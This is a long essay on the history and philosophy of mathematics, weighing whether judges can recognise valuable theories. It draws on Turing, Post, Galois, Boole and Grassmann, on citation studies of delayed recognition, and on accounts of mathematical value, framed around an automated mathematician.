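| 1937 | Turing designs an electric multiplier that uses telegraph relays |
| 1939 | Turing starts on an analogue machine for studying the Riemann hypothesis |
| Spring 1945 | Von Neumann completes a draft design for a stored-program computer, the EDVAC |
| End of 1945 | Turing completes his own design, the ACE |
| 1947 | Turing calls such computers "practical versions of the universal machine" |
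| June 1948 | The first stored-program electronic computer runs in Manchester |
| May 1950 | A reduced version of the ACE runs its first program |

Historians disagree about whether Turing's paper contributed to the development of the modern computer. Copeland and Proudfoot, in *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer*, argue that Turing conceived the computer's basic principle and that von Neumann passed it on to American engineers. Much of their evidence is testimony from people who worked with von Neumann. The physicist Stanley Frankel recalled that von Neumann urged him to study Turing's paper in about 1943 or 1944 and credited Turing with the fundamental idea. Julian Bigelow, chief engineer of von Neumann's computer at Princeton, called the universal machine "the germinal idea".

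Corry thinks the connection is mostly hindsight. Neither machine that Turing worked on before the war used the universal machine. The 1939 machine was meant to add up waves with pulley wheels, like a tide-predicting device in Liverpool, and Turing could think of no use for it beyond the problem he had designed it for. Corry also notes that neither of the 1945 designs mentions the universal machine.

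Both sides cite a draft note, written while Turing was working on the ACE, in which he explains that his 1936 machine would not make a practical computer because the time needed to reach an item on a single long tape grows with the amount stored. Copeland and Proudfoot take this as a sign that he was relating the new design to the old idea, while Corry thinks it shows how much the two differed. Surviving notes from a 1945 lecture show that von Neumann explained the universal machine clearly. He used it to discuss what machines can compute in principle, but did not draw on it in his papers on how to build a computer.

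Turing's place in the history of the computer is still disputed. *Actually, Turing Did Not Invent the Computer* (Haigh, 2014) separates that history from the history of computer science, where the Turing machine became the main abstract model. HuffPost's *What Apple and Microsoft Owe to Turing* (2013) takes Turing's side but concedes that there is no consensus on his place in the computer's history.

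People took years to recognise the theory's importance for computers. If Frankel remembered correctly, von Neumann was promoting Turing's paper seven or eight years after it appeared, but Corry dates the link between the theory and computers later still. Copeland and Proudfoot believe that Turing wanted to build a universal machine from the start, but he published nothing about this in the 1930s, so his readers could not have known. Those readers also had no fast electronics with which to build one. Wolfram gives the latest date, saying that people did not widely accept how universal these machines are until about the 1980s, though he thinks his own work may have helped to persuade them.

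This record partly supports the third premise, that judges cannot see the value of a piece of work from what they receive. Specialists in 1936 saw enough value in the theory to preserve it and build on it. They could not have seen its value for computing by reading the paper more carefully, because much of that value depended on later inventions.

### Emil Post's results of 1921

Emil Post, an American logician, had reached many of the same results fifteen years earlier. He started from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. In his doctoral thesis, he gave a procedure for deciding which formulas of propositional logic, the simplest part of *Principia*, are theorems. As a research fellow at Princeton in 1920–21, he hoped to find such a procedure for the whole system. Urquhart (2008) emphasises in *Emil Post* that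 Post set his own problems, whereas most of the other leading logicians of the period took theirs more or less directly from Hilbert.

Post treated a formal system as a set of rules for rewriting strings of symbols, and tried to reduce complicated systems to simple ones. He called one simple kind of system "tag". In his standard example, each step adds 00 to the end of a string that begins with 0, or 1101 to the end of a string that begins with 1, and then deletes the first three symbols. Starting from 1010, the string becomes 01101, then 0100, 000, 00 and 0, and then vanishes. Every string that Post tried either vanished or began to repeat, but he could not prove that this always happens, and Stillwell knew of no proof in 2004.

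In 1921 Post found that he could reduce large parts of *Principia*, and apparently all of it, to what he called normal systems. A rule in a normal system only removes a fixed string from the front and adds another at the end. This looked like progress until he realised that these simple systems must be as hard to predict as *Principia* itself. So he reversed his plan and argued for the opposite conclusion in four steps.

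1. Normal systems can generate any set of strings that a finite procedure can generate. This was Post's counterpart of the Church–Turing thesis.
2. One can list all the normal systems. Let D be the set of numbers n for which the nth system does not generate a string of n copies of the letter a.
3. If some procedure could decide what each system generates, it could also generate D. By step 1, D would then belong to some system on the list, say the kth. But D differs from what the kth system generates over the number k, so there is no such procedure.
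4. A consistent formal system that proved every truth about what normal systems generate would provide such a procedure, because one could list its theorems and wait for the answer. So no such system exists.

The fourth step is a general form of the incompleteness theorem that Gödel published in 1931. Post also had a counterpart of the universal machine, a single normal system that can derive every true statement of the form "system S generates string P". According to Stillwell, Post had in effect set himself most of the work that Gödel, Church and Turing did between 1931 and 1936.

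### Why Post did not publish

Illness was one reason. The excitement of these discoveries brought on Post's first attack of manic depression. A second attack ended his time as an instructor at Cornell University, and for much of the 1920s he taught at a high school in New York. To avoid further attacks he limited his research to three hours a day.

Post also expected editors to reject the work. While he was making these discoveries, the *Annals of Mathematics* returned another of his papers with a mixed referee's report and no commitment to publish. He concluded that no journal would take the long technical reductions, and that without them the revolutionary part would seem "idle chatter".

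Post's own standards also held him back. He wanted to establish the first step of his argument beyond doubt, and believed this required a psychological analysis of how people carry out finite processes. Urquhart considers this goal hopeless, because no argument can make such a claim completely certain. Gödel avoided the difficulty by proving a theorem about a particular kind of formal system. Turing made an analysis much like the one Post wanted, and published it as a persuasive argument.

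Post returned to the subject in 1936 with a short paper about a worker in an endless row of boxes. The worker can mark a box, erase a mark, move one box left or right, and check whether the current box is marked. Post's model is almost exactly a Turing machine. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* received the paper on 7 October, a little over four months after Turing's paper reached its journal, and Church added a note confirming that Post had worked independently of Turing.

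In October 1938 Post met Gödel in New York and told him about his own earlier discoveries. He later wrote to apologise for his excitement, saying he had dreamed for fifteen years of astounding the mathematical world. In 1941 he submitted a long account of the 1921 work to the *American Journal of Mathematics*. Weyl, then its editor, rejected it the following March, writing that the work had not found due recognition twenty years earlier, but that "we cannot turn the clock back". A shortened version appeared in 1943 and the full account in 1965, eleven years after Post's death.

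Post did not submit his theory in 1921, so judges had no chance to recognise its value then, although Weyl's sympathetic words might suggest that they had failed to. By the time Post did submit it, other people had already published the results, which gave Weyl an ordinary reason to refuse it. Post's case is therefore weak evidence about whether judges could have recognised the theory, but it does show that an author who expects rejection may never submit the work.

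The paper that the *Annals* returned is better evidence of poor judgement. It classified the families of true-or-false functions that are closed under composition, meaning that feeding functions in a family into one another always produces a function in the same family. Post published these results in 1941, in a notation that modern logicians find almost unreadable. Logicians nearly forgot the results for decades, but theoretical computer scientists now use them often. The notation may explain this neglect, but not the response in 1921, because Post's earlier version used familiar truth tables.

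### Would someone else have found the theory?

The fifth premise is that nobody soon reaches the same theory by a different route. The history of computability is strong evidence that this premise does not apply to Turing machines. Post left his results in his notebooks, but other people had published the main conclusions by the end of 1936. If Turing had published nothing, logicians would still have had Church's answer to Hilbert's decision problem and Post's paper about the worker.

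Some of these discoveries were more independent than others. Post had read Church's work before he wrote his 1936 paper. His 1921 results are better evidence of independent discovery, because Gödel, Church and Turing had not yet published theirs. But he still shared a background with them. Stillwell describes how symbolic logic, set theory and the axiomatic method came together around 1900 in the idea of a formal system. Once mathematicians had systems in which a proof was a string of symbols, it was natural to ask which strings the rules could produce. Post, Gödel, Church and Turing also all knew Cantor's diagonal argument.

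An equivalent theory can lack some of what made the original valuable. Wolfram thinks that of the definitions from the 1930s, only Turing's made the idea of a universal computer at all clear. Logicians could have settled Hilbert's question with Church's definition alone, without noticing that one machine can do the work of all the others. Wolfram doubts that missing this idea would have prevented digital computers, because engineers were already improving calculators for practical reasons.

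Shared questions explain much of the convergence in the 1930s. A machine that explored arbitrary axioms could produce a theory far from anything people were asking about, and nobody would then have a particular reason to look for it. But people can reach some concepts from many starting points, and may come across them while looking for something else. Post began with the rewriting of symbols, Church with functions and Turing with a clerk doing calculations, and their definitions turned out to be equivalent. Post even came to the problem of tag twice, while working on two different questions.

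The parcel of 1900 answered no question that its judges were asking. Yet Post had found much of its contents by 1921, because interest in formal systems had grown in the meantime and led him to the theory. The fifth premise is therefore more plausible for theories whose questions take centuries to arise or never arise, and the convergence of the 1930s gives little evidence about such theories.

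## Other mathematics that was neglected, and what it can prove

Logicians took up Turing's theory soon after he published it, so his case is poor evidence about theories that experts reject. The usual example of such a theory is the work of Évariste Galois, a French student who died after a duel in 1832, aged 20. A year earlier, the Academy of Sciences in Paris had declined to approve his main paper, which later became one of the foundations of modern algebra. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel and Sanderson treat it as an idea whose value took about a hundred years to become clear.

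### Lagrange, Abel and the fifth-degree equation

Schoolchildren learn a formula for solving ax² + bx + c = 0 that uses only the coefficients, the four arithmetic operations and a square root. In the sixteenth century, Italian mathematicians found longer formulas of this type, which also use cube roots, for equations of degree three and four. Nobody could find one for degree five. Niels Henrik Abel, a young Norwegian, at first thought he had, and an article from the Académie des sciences reports that Galois made the same mistake.

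In 1770–71 Joseph-Louis Lagrange looked for the reason that the older formulas worked, and found it in symmetry. Suppose a fourth-degree equation has roots a, b, c and d. There are 24 ways to permute them, but the expression ab + cd takes only three values under all 24:

p = ab + cd, q = ac + bd, r = ad + bc.

Permuting the roots only reorders p, q and r, so p + q + r, pq + pr + qr and pqr stay the same. Mathematicians already knew how to calculate any expression with this property from the coefficients of the original equation. So p, q and r are the roots of a third-degree equation with known coefficients. The older formula gives p, q and r, and taking a few square roots then gives a, b, c and d.

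For degree five, the same strategy needs an expression in the five roots that takes only three or four values under all 120 permutations, but no such expression exists. Some expressions take one or two values, but they do not help enough. Lagrange did not solve any new equation, so, as Sanderson points out, his contemporaries had no result to judge his idea by. Most of them were also more interested in applications to physics.

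Abel, who had read Lagrange, proved in 1824 that there is no general formula for solving equations of degree five. Klainerman notes that mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's framework became fundamental throughout mathematics and science.

### What Galois added

Abel's theorem rules out a single formula for all fifth-degree equations, but some of these equations still have roots that one can write down. For example, one solution of x⁵ − 2 = 0 is the fifth root of 2. Galois wanted to know which equations can be solved this way. His answer depends on what mathematicians now call the Galois group of an equation.

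The equation x⁴ − 5x² + 6 = 0 has the roots √2, −√2, √3 and −√3. These roots satisfy relations with rational coefficients. For example, the first two add to zero, and the square of the first is 2. The Galois group consists of the permutations that keep all such relations true. Exchanging √2 and −√2 keeps them true, and so does exchanging √3 and −√3. Exchanging √2 and √3 does not, because the square of the first root would then be 3. Only four of the 24 permutations belong to the group: the two permitted exchanges, both together, and the permutation that moves nothing.

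In modern language, an equation is solvable by arithmetic and taking roots exactly when a chain of smaller and smaller groups leads from its group to the one containing only the permutation that moves nothing. The size of each group must be a prime number times the size of the next. Each smaller group must also be normal in the one before it, which means that relabelling the solutions by any permutation in the larger group leaves the smaller group as a whole unchanged. For x⁵ − x − 1 = 0, the group contains all 120 permutations of the five solutions. The chain can go from this group to one with 60 members, but the only smaller normal group inside that one has a single member, and 60 is not a prime number. The chain can't be completed, so the solutions can't be written using only arithmetic and roots.

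Galois's main memoir is short and cryptic, and most of its proofs are missing. In *Évariste Galois and the Social Time of Mathematics*, Ehrhardt (2011) argues that the memoir does not contain what readers now recognise as Galois theory, which rests on the structural algebra of the 1920s and 1930s. The judges of 1831 therefore saw much less of the theory than a modern student does.

### Three submissions to the Academy

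Augustin-Louis Cauchy presented two papers by Galois to the Academy in May and June 1829. Galois very probably withdrew them in January 1830, although East Tennessee State University's *The Bicentennial of Evariste Galois* repeats the popular story that Cauchy lost them. According to the encyclopedia entry *Galois, Evariste*, Cauchy had to advise Galois to take account of Abel's results. Galois submitted a new version for the Academy's grand prize in February 1830. Joseph Fourier, the Academy's secretary, died that May, and the manuscript disappeared. The prize went to Carl Jacobi and, posthumously, to Abel.

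Galois submitted a third version of his memoir in January 1831, and this time two academicians, Siméon-Denis Poisson and Sylvestre-François Lacroix, studied it. They reported in July that the reasoning was "neither clear enough nor developed enough". Ehrhardt (2010) explains that they preferred to wait until Galois had published his whole work before forming a final opinion, rather than reject the memoir outright.

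In a report quoted by Ehrhardt (2021), Poisson and Lacroix also complained that Galois's memoir did not give the condition for solvability that its title had promised. Galois had proved that an equation of prime degree that does not factor is solvable by radicals exactly when all its solutions can be expressed rationally in terms of any two of them. Poisson and Lacroix wanted a test they could apply to the coefficients, and Galois's criterion is hard to use without already knowing a lot about the solutions.

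Their complaint about clarity was fair, and a machine-checked proof would have resolved it. They would still have objected to the missing condition, because they expected a calculation, but Galois described how the solutions are related to one another.

Galois's experience was not unusual. Ehrhardt found that the Academy also ignored or rejected the first submissions of Charles Sturm and Joseph Liouville, who both went on to have successful careers. Many manuscripts never got a reply, so even a negative report was encouraging.

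### From Liouville to Jordan

On the eve of the duel, Galois summarised his discoveries in a letter to his friend Auguste Chevalier, who had it printed that September. It attracted little attention from mathematicians. In 1843 Chevalier gave the manuscripts to Liouville, who published the main ones in 1846. Sanderson, speaking from memory, says there were five attempts at publication and a twenty-year wait for Liouville. According to historians, there were three rounds of submission, and Liouville received the manuscripts 11 years after the duel and published them after 14.

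Liouville's edition did not fill the gaps that the Academy had complained about, yet Ehrhardt reports that commentators all over Europe began to study the memoir after 1846. Better writing cannot explain the change, but Liouville's reputation and his journal probably can. Liouville had also reconstructed the arguments, which Poisson and Lacroix had not done, and filled about 25 pages with notes in the process. He had no application as evidence that the effort would be worthwhile.

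Other readers took longer to understand Galois. Joseph-Alfred Serret, who had attended Liouville's lectures, praised him in a textbook of 1849 but admitted that he did not yet fully understand him. Camille Jordan came to understand the ideas in the 1860s and developed them in a 667-page treatise of 1870, which he called a mere commentary on Galois. *On Jordan's measurements* (2011) points out that an Italian journal immediately presented the treatise's theory in four papers, although historians have often thought that few people took up the treatise.

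The usual story may also exaggerate how long Galois's work went unused. Brechenmacher (2011), in *Galois Got his Gun*, notes that Galois was already a public figure in the 1830s. Nineteenth-century mathematicians often came to his work through special problems, such as the equations connected with elliptic functions. Later historians paid less attention to these uses because they did not fit the story of group theory.

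Cauchy also invented groups of permutations, in 1845 and almost certainly independently of Galois, according to Hollings's Oxford lecture notes. If Chevalier had lost Galois's manuscripts, mathematicians would still have had groups, though they might have taken longer to learn how to use them to understand equations.

### A verification loop a century long

In a verification loop, someone tries an idea, finds out whether it worked and adjusts. When AI companies train models on mathematics, the loop often takes seconds, because a program can check the answer. Patel says the loop for group theory may have been a hundred years long, since the evidence that it was a productive concept included its later uses in physics and cryptography. Sanderson instead counts from Lagrange's first hint about symmetry to something like modern group theory, which took about a hundred years, from Lagrange's memoir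 of 1770–71 to Jordan's treatise of 1870.

The uses in physics took even longer. In 1964 Murray Gell-Mann proposed that protons and many other particles consist of smaller ones, which he called quarks. The known particles fell into families of eight and ten that matched patterns belonging to a particular group. The simplest pattern for that group has three members, which matched no known particles, and Gell-Mann suggested that they were three kinds of quark. His proposal came 133 years after the Academy's report, and it used continuous groups, whose theory Sophus Lie developed from the 1870s onwards, rather than Galois's permutation groups.

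Nobody could train a machine with rewards that arrive after 133 years, but groups proved useful long before physicists applied them to quarks. By 1870 mathematicians could use them to settle century-old questions about equations, and in the 1890s crystallographers used them to classify the possible symmetries of crystals. Training with earlier feedback might have rewarded these successes. It would still have given no credit to Lagrange, who raised a good question but did not answer it.

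### Three other causes of neglect

Hermann Grassmann, a schoolteacher in Stettin, published a general theory of what we now call vectors in 1844. It covered spaces with any number of dimensions and included much of the linear algebra now taught to first-year university students. The book opened with a long philosophical discussion and used his own terminology. August Möbius, one of the mathematicians best placed to understand it, declined to review it and admitted that he had never got past the first few sheets. In 1864 the publisher pulped about 600 unsold copies. By then Grassmann had rewritten the whole theory in the style of Euclid, with definitions, theorems and proofs, but few people read that version either. Bad presentation was clearly part of the trouble, but writing more clearly did not quickly repair his reputation as an obscure author.

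George Boole's algebra of logic, published in 1847, had plenty of readers. Boole became a professor two years later, and logicians improved his system throughout the century. But it had no practical use until 1937, when Claude Shannon, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied it to electrical switches in his master's thesis. Suppose 1 stands for a closed switch and 0 for an open one. Two switches in a row pass current only if both are closed, which is written xy. Two switches side by side pass current if at least one is closed, which is written x + y, where 1 + 1 = 1. The identity xy + xz = x(y + z) then shows that a circuit with three switches can replace one with four.

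No reader in 1847 could have predicted this use of Boole's algebra by studying it more carefully, because the large switching circuits of telephone exchanges did not exist yet. But engineers might not have needed Boole. In Japan in the 1930s, Akira Nakashima worked out similar rules by studying circuits, and apparently noticed only later that they matched an existing algebra.

Existing beliefs held back non-Euclidean geometry. Euclid's geometry allows exactly one parallel to a given line through a point not on the line. Nikolai Lobachevsky in Russia and János Bolyai in Hungary each worked out a geometry with more than one, in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees, and published in 1829 and 1832 respectively. Many educated people agreed with Immanuel Kant that the mind could conceive of space only as Euclid had described it. A referee for the Academy in St Petersburg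 dismissed Lobachevsky's work, and Carl Friedrich Gauss, who had reached similar conclusions, did not publish them because he feared an outcry.

Opinion changed in the 1860s, partly because readers could now see Gauss's approving letters. In 1868 Eugenio Beltrami also showed how to build a model of the new geometry inside Euclidean geometry, so any contradiction in the new geometry would produce one in Euclid's. Doubters could then accept the theory as sound without believing anything strange about physical space.

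### Shannon's bit and the test of time

Shannon also introduced the bit. When Patel asked Terence Tao how anyone would spot the next such idea, Tao replied that a lot of it is "the test of time". Many great ideas were poorly received at first, and people came to value them only when other scientists took them further. Tao's example is deep learning, the approach behind today's AI, which for many years was a small and controversial part of the field.

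Tao doubts that anyone can grade an achievement objectively in isolation, because so much depends on later events. He thinks it may never be possible to train a model to do this using rewards, as one can for more localised problems. Human scientists reach agreement about a single paper after a few years of debate, but he says this cannot work for a thousand new papers a day.

Patel's example, the bit, was recognised quickly. Shannon published his theory of information in 1948, and researchers in engineering, psychology and linguistics were soon using it. By 1956 he was complaining that the theory had become a bandwagon. This is quite unlike the case of Galois, because Shannon's readers already had a use for the idea.

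The test also applies only to ideas that somebody tries. If people had developed the theory in the parcel of 1900 for thirty years without result, that would have been evidence against it, but if they had ignored it for thirty years, that would have been no evidence either way. When an idea succeeds, part of its usefulness may come from being widely adopted. Tao says that base ten is useful to us mainly because everybody else uses it.

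### The cases that history leaves out

Galois, Grassmann, Boole and Lobachevsky are familiar names because somebody eventually took up their work. A valuable theory that nobody ever took up would not appear in a history of mathematics, so drawing conclusions from the known cases alone would be survivorship bias. Ten rescued theories are equally compatible with no permanent losses and with a thousand. Historians cannot work out the rate of permanent loss because they cannot observe how many valuable theories disappeared.

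The rescued cases do at least show that competent people can read a valuable theory and decline to support it, and that recognition can be delayed for decades. They also show how much can depend on luck. Galois's papers survived because a friend kept them for 11 years and then found the right editor.

A list of mathematicians whose neglected work was later recognised can also make neglect look like a sign of quality. In 1775, more than fifty years before it received Galois's papers, the Academy in Paris announced it would no longer examine proposed methods for squaring the circle or designs for perpetual motion machines. It had received a great many, and all of them had been wrong. A proof assistant could now reject the false claims, but it could not filter out correct theorems that are worthless.

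Early admiration is no safer a guide. Tao gives the example of Bode's law, an eighteenth-century rule for the distances of the planets from the Sun. If the Earth's distance is 1, the rule gives most of the others by adding 0.4 to 0.3, 0.6, 1.2 and so on, doubling each time. It predicted 19.6 for the next planet beyond Saturn, and Uranus, discovered in 1781, is at 19.2. It also predicted a planet at 2.8, where none was known, and an astronomer found Ceres there in 1801. People were excited by what seemed to be a new law of nature. But Neptune, discovered in 1846, is at about 30 instead of the predicted 38.8, and the rule now looks like a coincidence.

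Bode's law was a claim about the world, so an observation could refute it. Observations can't refute a correct mathematical theory, but mathematicians can lose interest in it. William Rowan Hamilton discovered quaternions, a system of four-part numbers, a year before Grassmann's book came out, and compared their importance to that of calculus. Quaternions had devoted followers for decades, but by the early twentieth century most physicists had replaced them with vectors, which are closer to Grassmann's neglected system. That judgement did not last either, because programmers later revived quaternions to rotate objects in computer graphics.

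### How often papers are recognised late

Researchers can use bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, to count neglected papers instead of collecting famous examples. Glänzel and Garfield (2004), in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, followed 450,000 articles published in 1980. They looked for papers that received few citations in their first five years but many in the next 15, meaning at least 50 citations or ten times the journal's long-run average. They found 60, or 1.3 in every 10,000. About seven were in mathematics. Papers with no citations after three to five years usually remained little cited, even in mathematics, where work ages slowly.

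Boole would have failed their test, because his algebra waited ninety years for Shannon and the study covered twenty. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, used a window of more than a century and 22,379,244 papers from all fields. A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that attracts a burst of citations after a long quiet period. Their measure compares a paper's citations with a straight line from its first year to its best year. If c<sub>t</sub> is the number of citations at age t, ℓ<sub>t</sub> the height of the line and t<sub>m</sub> the age at the peak, the score is

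B = the sum, from t = 0 to t<sub>m</sub>, of (ℓ<sub>t</sub> − c<sub>t</sub>) / max(1, c<sub>t</sub>).

A paper whose citations rise steadily scores 0. One that gets no citations until ten years after publication, when it gets ten, scores 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45. The highest score in the study, 11,600, went to a 1906 chemistry paper whose citations began to rise sharply in 2002.

Ke and colleagues found no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, and concluded that delayed recognition is not exceptional. Their disagreement with Glänzel and Garfield is mostly about definitions, since both studies found that very long delays followed by great success are rare, while mild delays are common. Physics, chemistry and mathematics had the most papers in the top 0.1%. For about 80% of the top sleeping beauties, at least three-quarters of the citations came from other disciplines,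 which suggests that papers often gain recognition when researchers in another field find a use for them.

Chance might explain some of these histories. In *A mathematical theory of citing*, a simulation in which scientists choose references largely at random produced a sleeping beauty, even though no paper was better than the rest. But a simple kind of chance does not explain the extreme cases. When Ke and colleagues reshuffled the citations among physics papers, the highest sleeping-beauty score was 30, compared with 1,722 in the real data.

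A more serious difficulty is that citations are a poor measure of neglect. Jean Leray's 1934 paper on viscous fluids is second on the study's list for mathematics, with an awakening in 1995, but specialists on the Navier–Stokes equations had been building on it for decades before then. A late burst of citations can reflect the growth of a field rather than a change of mind about the work.

The study also leaves out the papers most relevant to permanent loss. Of the about 35.2 million papers in its database, the analysis dropped the 12.8 million with no recorded citations. Most of these were probably unimportant, but citation counts could not identify the exceptions. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) cites an earlier finding that the chance of an awakening falls rapidly the longer a deep sleep lasts. Filippo Radicchi, one of Ke's co-authors, told Nature (2015) that he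 would expect a ten-year-old paper with no citations to stay at zero forever. His prediction is about whether a paper gets attention, so it would apply equally to a worthless paper and to a good one that nobody ever opened.

### Which obstacles an AI author could remove

An AI author could fix much of the bad writing. It could supply the missing steps in Galois's proofs, or rewrite Grassmann's book for geometers and again for physicists. It could also answer questions without tiring, so Poisson and Lacroix could have asked for clarification as soon as they got stuck.

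A well-known company can also partly overcome low status by announcing a result to thousands of readers within hours, which Liouville could not do. But this works for only a few results at a time, and a company that praised every theory its system produced would soon lose its influence. Information overload, another recognised cause of neglect, would get worse. High status doesn't guarantee attention either. The top sleeping beauties include a 1935 paper on quantum mechanics by Albert Einstein and two colleagues, with an awakening in 1994.

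Resistance based on belief is harder to overcome, but a machine could use the method behind Beltrami's model and try to translate its theory into one that the judges already accept. A successful translation would prove that the new theory is consistent if the old one is, though the judges might still find the new theory pointless.

Some mathematics was neglected because there was not yet a problem for it to solve, and no author could have changed that. Boole could not have shown his readers a telephone exchange, just as an AI in 1900 could not have shown its judges a programmable computer. The AI could have searched the open questions of the day for one that its theory answered, but that search fails when the right question does not exist yet. Better judges could then only guess at the theory's value, though they might guess well, as Liouville did.

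## Whether mathematics can have value that nobody recognises

Under the argument's second premise, some of the theories an automated mathematician forms are valuable, whatever the judges think of them. Judges can guess well or badly about a theory's value only if it has one. Whether a theory can be valuable regardless of what the judges think depends on what mathematical value is. On one account, people give mathematics its value by caring about it. On another, the value lies in the mathematics itself, in what its ideas connect and how general they are. Value could also come from usefulness in other mathematics, science or engineering. Many mathematicians mix these accounts, but they lead to different conclusions about the judges of 1900.

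### Value that people assign

Logic provides no basis for ranking one true theorem above another, and most theorems have no direct practical use. Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, concludes that whatever makes some theorems significant must come from people. He compares mathematicians to gold appraisers after somebody learns to make gold. The appraisers wouldn't be cheating if they lowered their valuations, and he thinks mathematicians may likewise change how they value proofs now that machines produce them easily.

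Braverman says mathematicians could once avoid discussing value, because a result counted if it advanced an established goal or solved a notoriously hard problem. Somebody still had to set the goals, and that work is harder to ignore once machines can solve hard problems on demand. He is happy for AI to help explore and evaluate mathematics, but he denies that a machine can decide what matters to us. He calls this point categorical, so better AI would not change it.

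That seems right, but a machine with no authority over what people value could still correctly predict that they would value a certain theory. Similarly, nobody can decide for a woman which music she enjoys, but a friend can often predict it, and may know of a record she has never heard and would love.

People can also misjudge what serves the goals they already have. In 1952 Kurt Heegner, a schoolteacher, solved a problem of Gauss's about which number systems of a certain kind allow only one factorisation into primes. Akshay Venkatesh, in *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, reports that mathematicians disregarded the proof until after Heegner's death, when they already had other proofs and found that his had been essentially valid. Heegner was an outsider, the textbook he relied on was imprecise in places, and its style of explicit calculation had gone out of fashion. The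 mathematicians who dismissed him wanted an answer to Gauss's question and did not notice that they had one. So people can misjudge mathematics even if they are the ones who assign all its value. The parcel of 1900 is a harder case, because it served no goal that its judges had.

The geometer William Thurston gave people an equally central place, but was more specific about what they get from mathematics. He argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians succeed when their work enables people to understand mathematics and think about it more clearly. The essay was a reply to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised speculative mathematics and used Thurston's work as an example. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that people who quote the essay often forget this.

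Thurston observed that people new to computers might print a table of the first 10,000 primes, then discover that they had really wanted understanding rather than the table. He also listed ways to think of a derivative, the basic concept of calculus, including the slope of a curve, the speed of a moving object, and the best straight-line approximation near a point. A formal definition makes the differences between these ideas disappear, but Thurston remembered learning each one as something new and working hard to reconcile it with the others.

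Thurston wrote, in a passage quoted in *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019), that "Mathematics only exists in a living community of mathematicians that spreads understanding". Taken literally, this means that a program extending a private copy of Mathlib would produce no mathematics until somebody read its output.

In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn wrote that a mathematician of Thurston's extraordinary power might get enough understanding through informal channels, but that he should be careful about assuming others could. If they are right, the same theory can give one reader understanding and another none, so Thurston's measure of success depends on whose understanding counts.

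If value comes from people, and a theory is worth whatever they now think it is worth, then "unrecognised value" is a contradiction. The phrase makes more sense if value includes what people come to care about later. But under the fourth premise, nobody develops what the judges reject, and nobody would come to care about a theory that nobody developed. This has the odd result that the judges would make their own verdict correct by rejecting a theory.

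To avoid this, the definition has to refer to what people *would* value if they studied the theory properly. It must then specify who these people are and what else they know. The judges of 1900 might still have regarded Turing machines as a curiosity after a year's study, while anyone who had seen a computer would not. People can also grow fond of almost anything after working on it for years, so their coming to value a theory is not always evidence that it is valuable.

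### Value in the mathematics itself

The English mathematician G. H. Hardy recalled a nightmare that Bertrand Russell had described to him. In about 2100, a library assistant is deciding which books to throw away. The assistant looks puzzled by the symbols in the last surviving copy of *Principia Mathematica* and hesitates. On Hardy's account of value, throwing the book away could be a mistake even if nobody alive at the time cared about it.

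In 1940, Hardy called a theorem serious if it connects significant ideas, and an idea significant if it has natural and illuminating links to many others. He thought significant ideas are general and deep, though he admitted he could define neither word precisely. (Researchers have since proposed formulas for related qualities.) A general idea is used in many kinds of proof. Hardy's example of a fact without generality was that 8712 and 9801 are the only four-digit numbers that are multiples of their own reversals (8712 = 4 × 2178 and 9801 = 9 × 1089). He thought this fact suited a puzzle column because it leads to nothing else.

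To explain depth, Hardy pictured mathematical ideas in layers. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes uses nothing deeper than division. But to prove an estimate of how many primes lie below a large number, mathematicians at first needed the modern theory of functions, which seems to have little to do with whole numbers. Hardy's example also shows that experts can misjudge depth, because in 1948 Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős proved the estimate without that theory.

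Hardy also looked for beauty, and found it in proofs that combine unexpectedness with inevitability and economy. The argument in such a proof is surprising and uses very simple tools, yet its conclusion is inescapable and far-reaching.

Hardy treated a theorem's influence only as evidence of its seriousness. Shakespeare had an enormous influence on English and the playwright Thomas Otway had almost none, but Hardy said Shakespeare was the better poet because he wrote better poetry, not because of his influence. A theorem could therefore be serious before it had influenced anybody. Hardy thought people need years of experience with mathematics to recognise a significant idea, so on his account people could easily misjudge a theorem.

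He also believed that mathematicians discover a reality that exists independently of them. One reason to agree is that people working on unrelated questions sometimes arrive at the same concept, as Post, Church and Turing did. Venkatesh gives another example. Mathematicians and physicists independently discovered that certain continuous groups come in pairs, and researchers only later found that the two discoveries were related. But Venkatesh leaves open whether such coincidences reflect the unity of the world, the connectedness of mathematical culture or the limits of our minds. People who share a culture and a type of brain might well arrive at the same concepts even if mathematics did not exist independently of them.

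Venkatesh's comparison of his own work with a machine's suggests that human minds have shaped some central concepts. AlphaProof, a prover from Google DeepMind, solved the competition problem of finding every pair of positive whole numbers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of a<sup>n</sup> + b and b<sup>n</sup> + a stops changing once n is large enough. The only such pair is a = b = 1. Venkatesh looked at remainders after division by one prime number at a time. AlphaProof looked at remainders after division by ab + 1, which is usually not prime, and so in effect handled all of its prime factors together.

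Number theorists like primes partly because the remainders left after dividing by a prime obey most of the rules of school algebra, including those for division, so mathematicians can reuse habits they already have. Nobody knows of a reason why AlphaProof should benefit in the same way. An automated mathematician might therefore choose concepts that people find awkward, and their awkwardness would not show that they were shallow.

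### Why single out one definition?

In 1937 Edward Huntington, who taught mathematics to engineers at Harvard, asked why anyone had thought of defining "a or b" as "not both not-a and not-b". He found that people choose such definitions freely, just as they choose the questions they ask and the axioms they start from. Once somebody asks what "a and (b or c)" equals, the axioms allow only one answer, "(a and b) or (a and c)", but they don't require anyone to ask. He concluded that such choices are a matter of human will and that mathematics does not explain them.

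Huntington's own research shows that the question has two parts. He was one of several Americans who looked for different sets of axioms for the same structure. In 1902 he defined a group with three axioms, and soon afterwards with four. Another mathematician used five. Much later, William McCune used a theorem-proving program to show that a single axiom is enough:

x · (y · (((z · z<sup>−1</sup>) · (u · y)<sup>−1</sup>) · x))<sup>−1</sup> = u.

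Venkatesh says he could never use this definition in a course, yet it picks out exactly the same structures as the definitions students learn. People choose between these versions for convenience, so the choice of wording is a human matter, as Huntington said. Why anyone should single out groups is a separate question.

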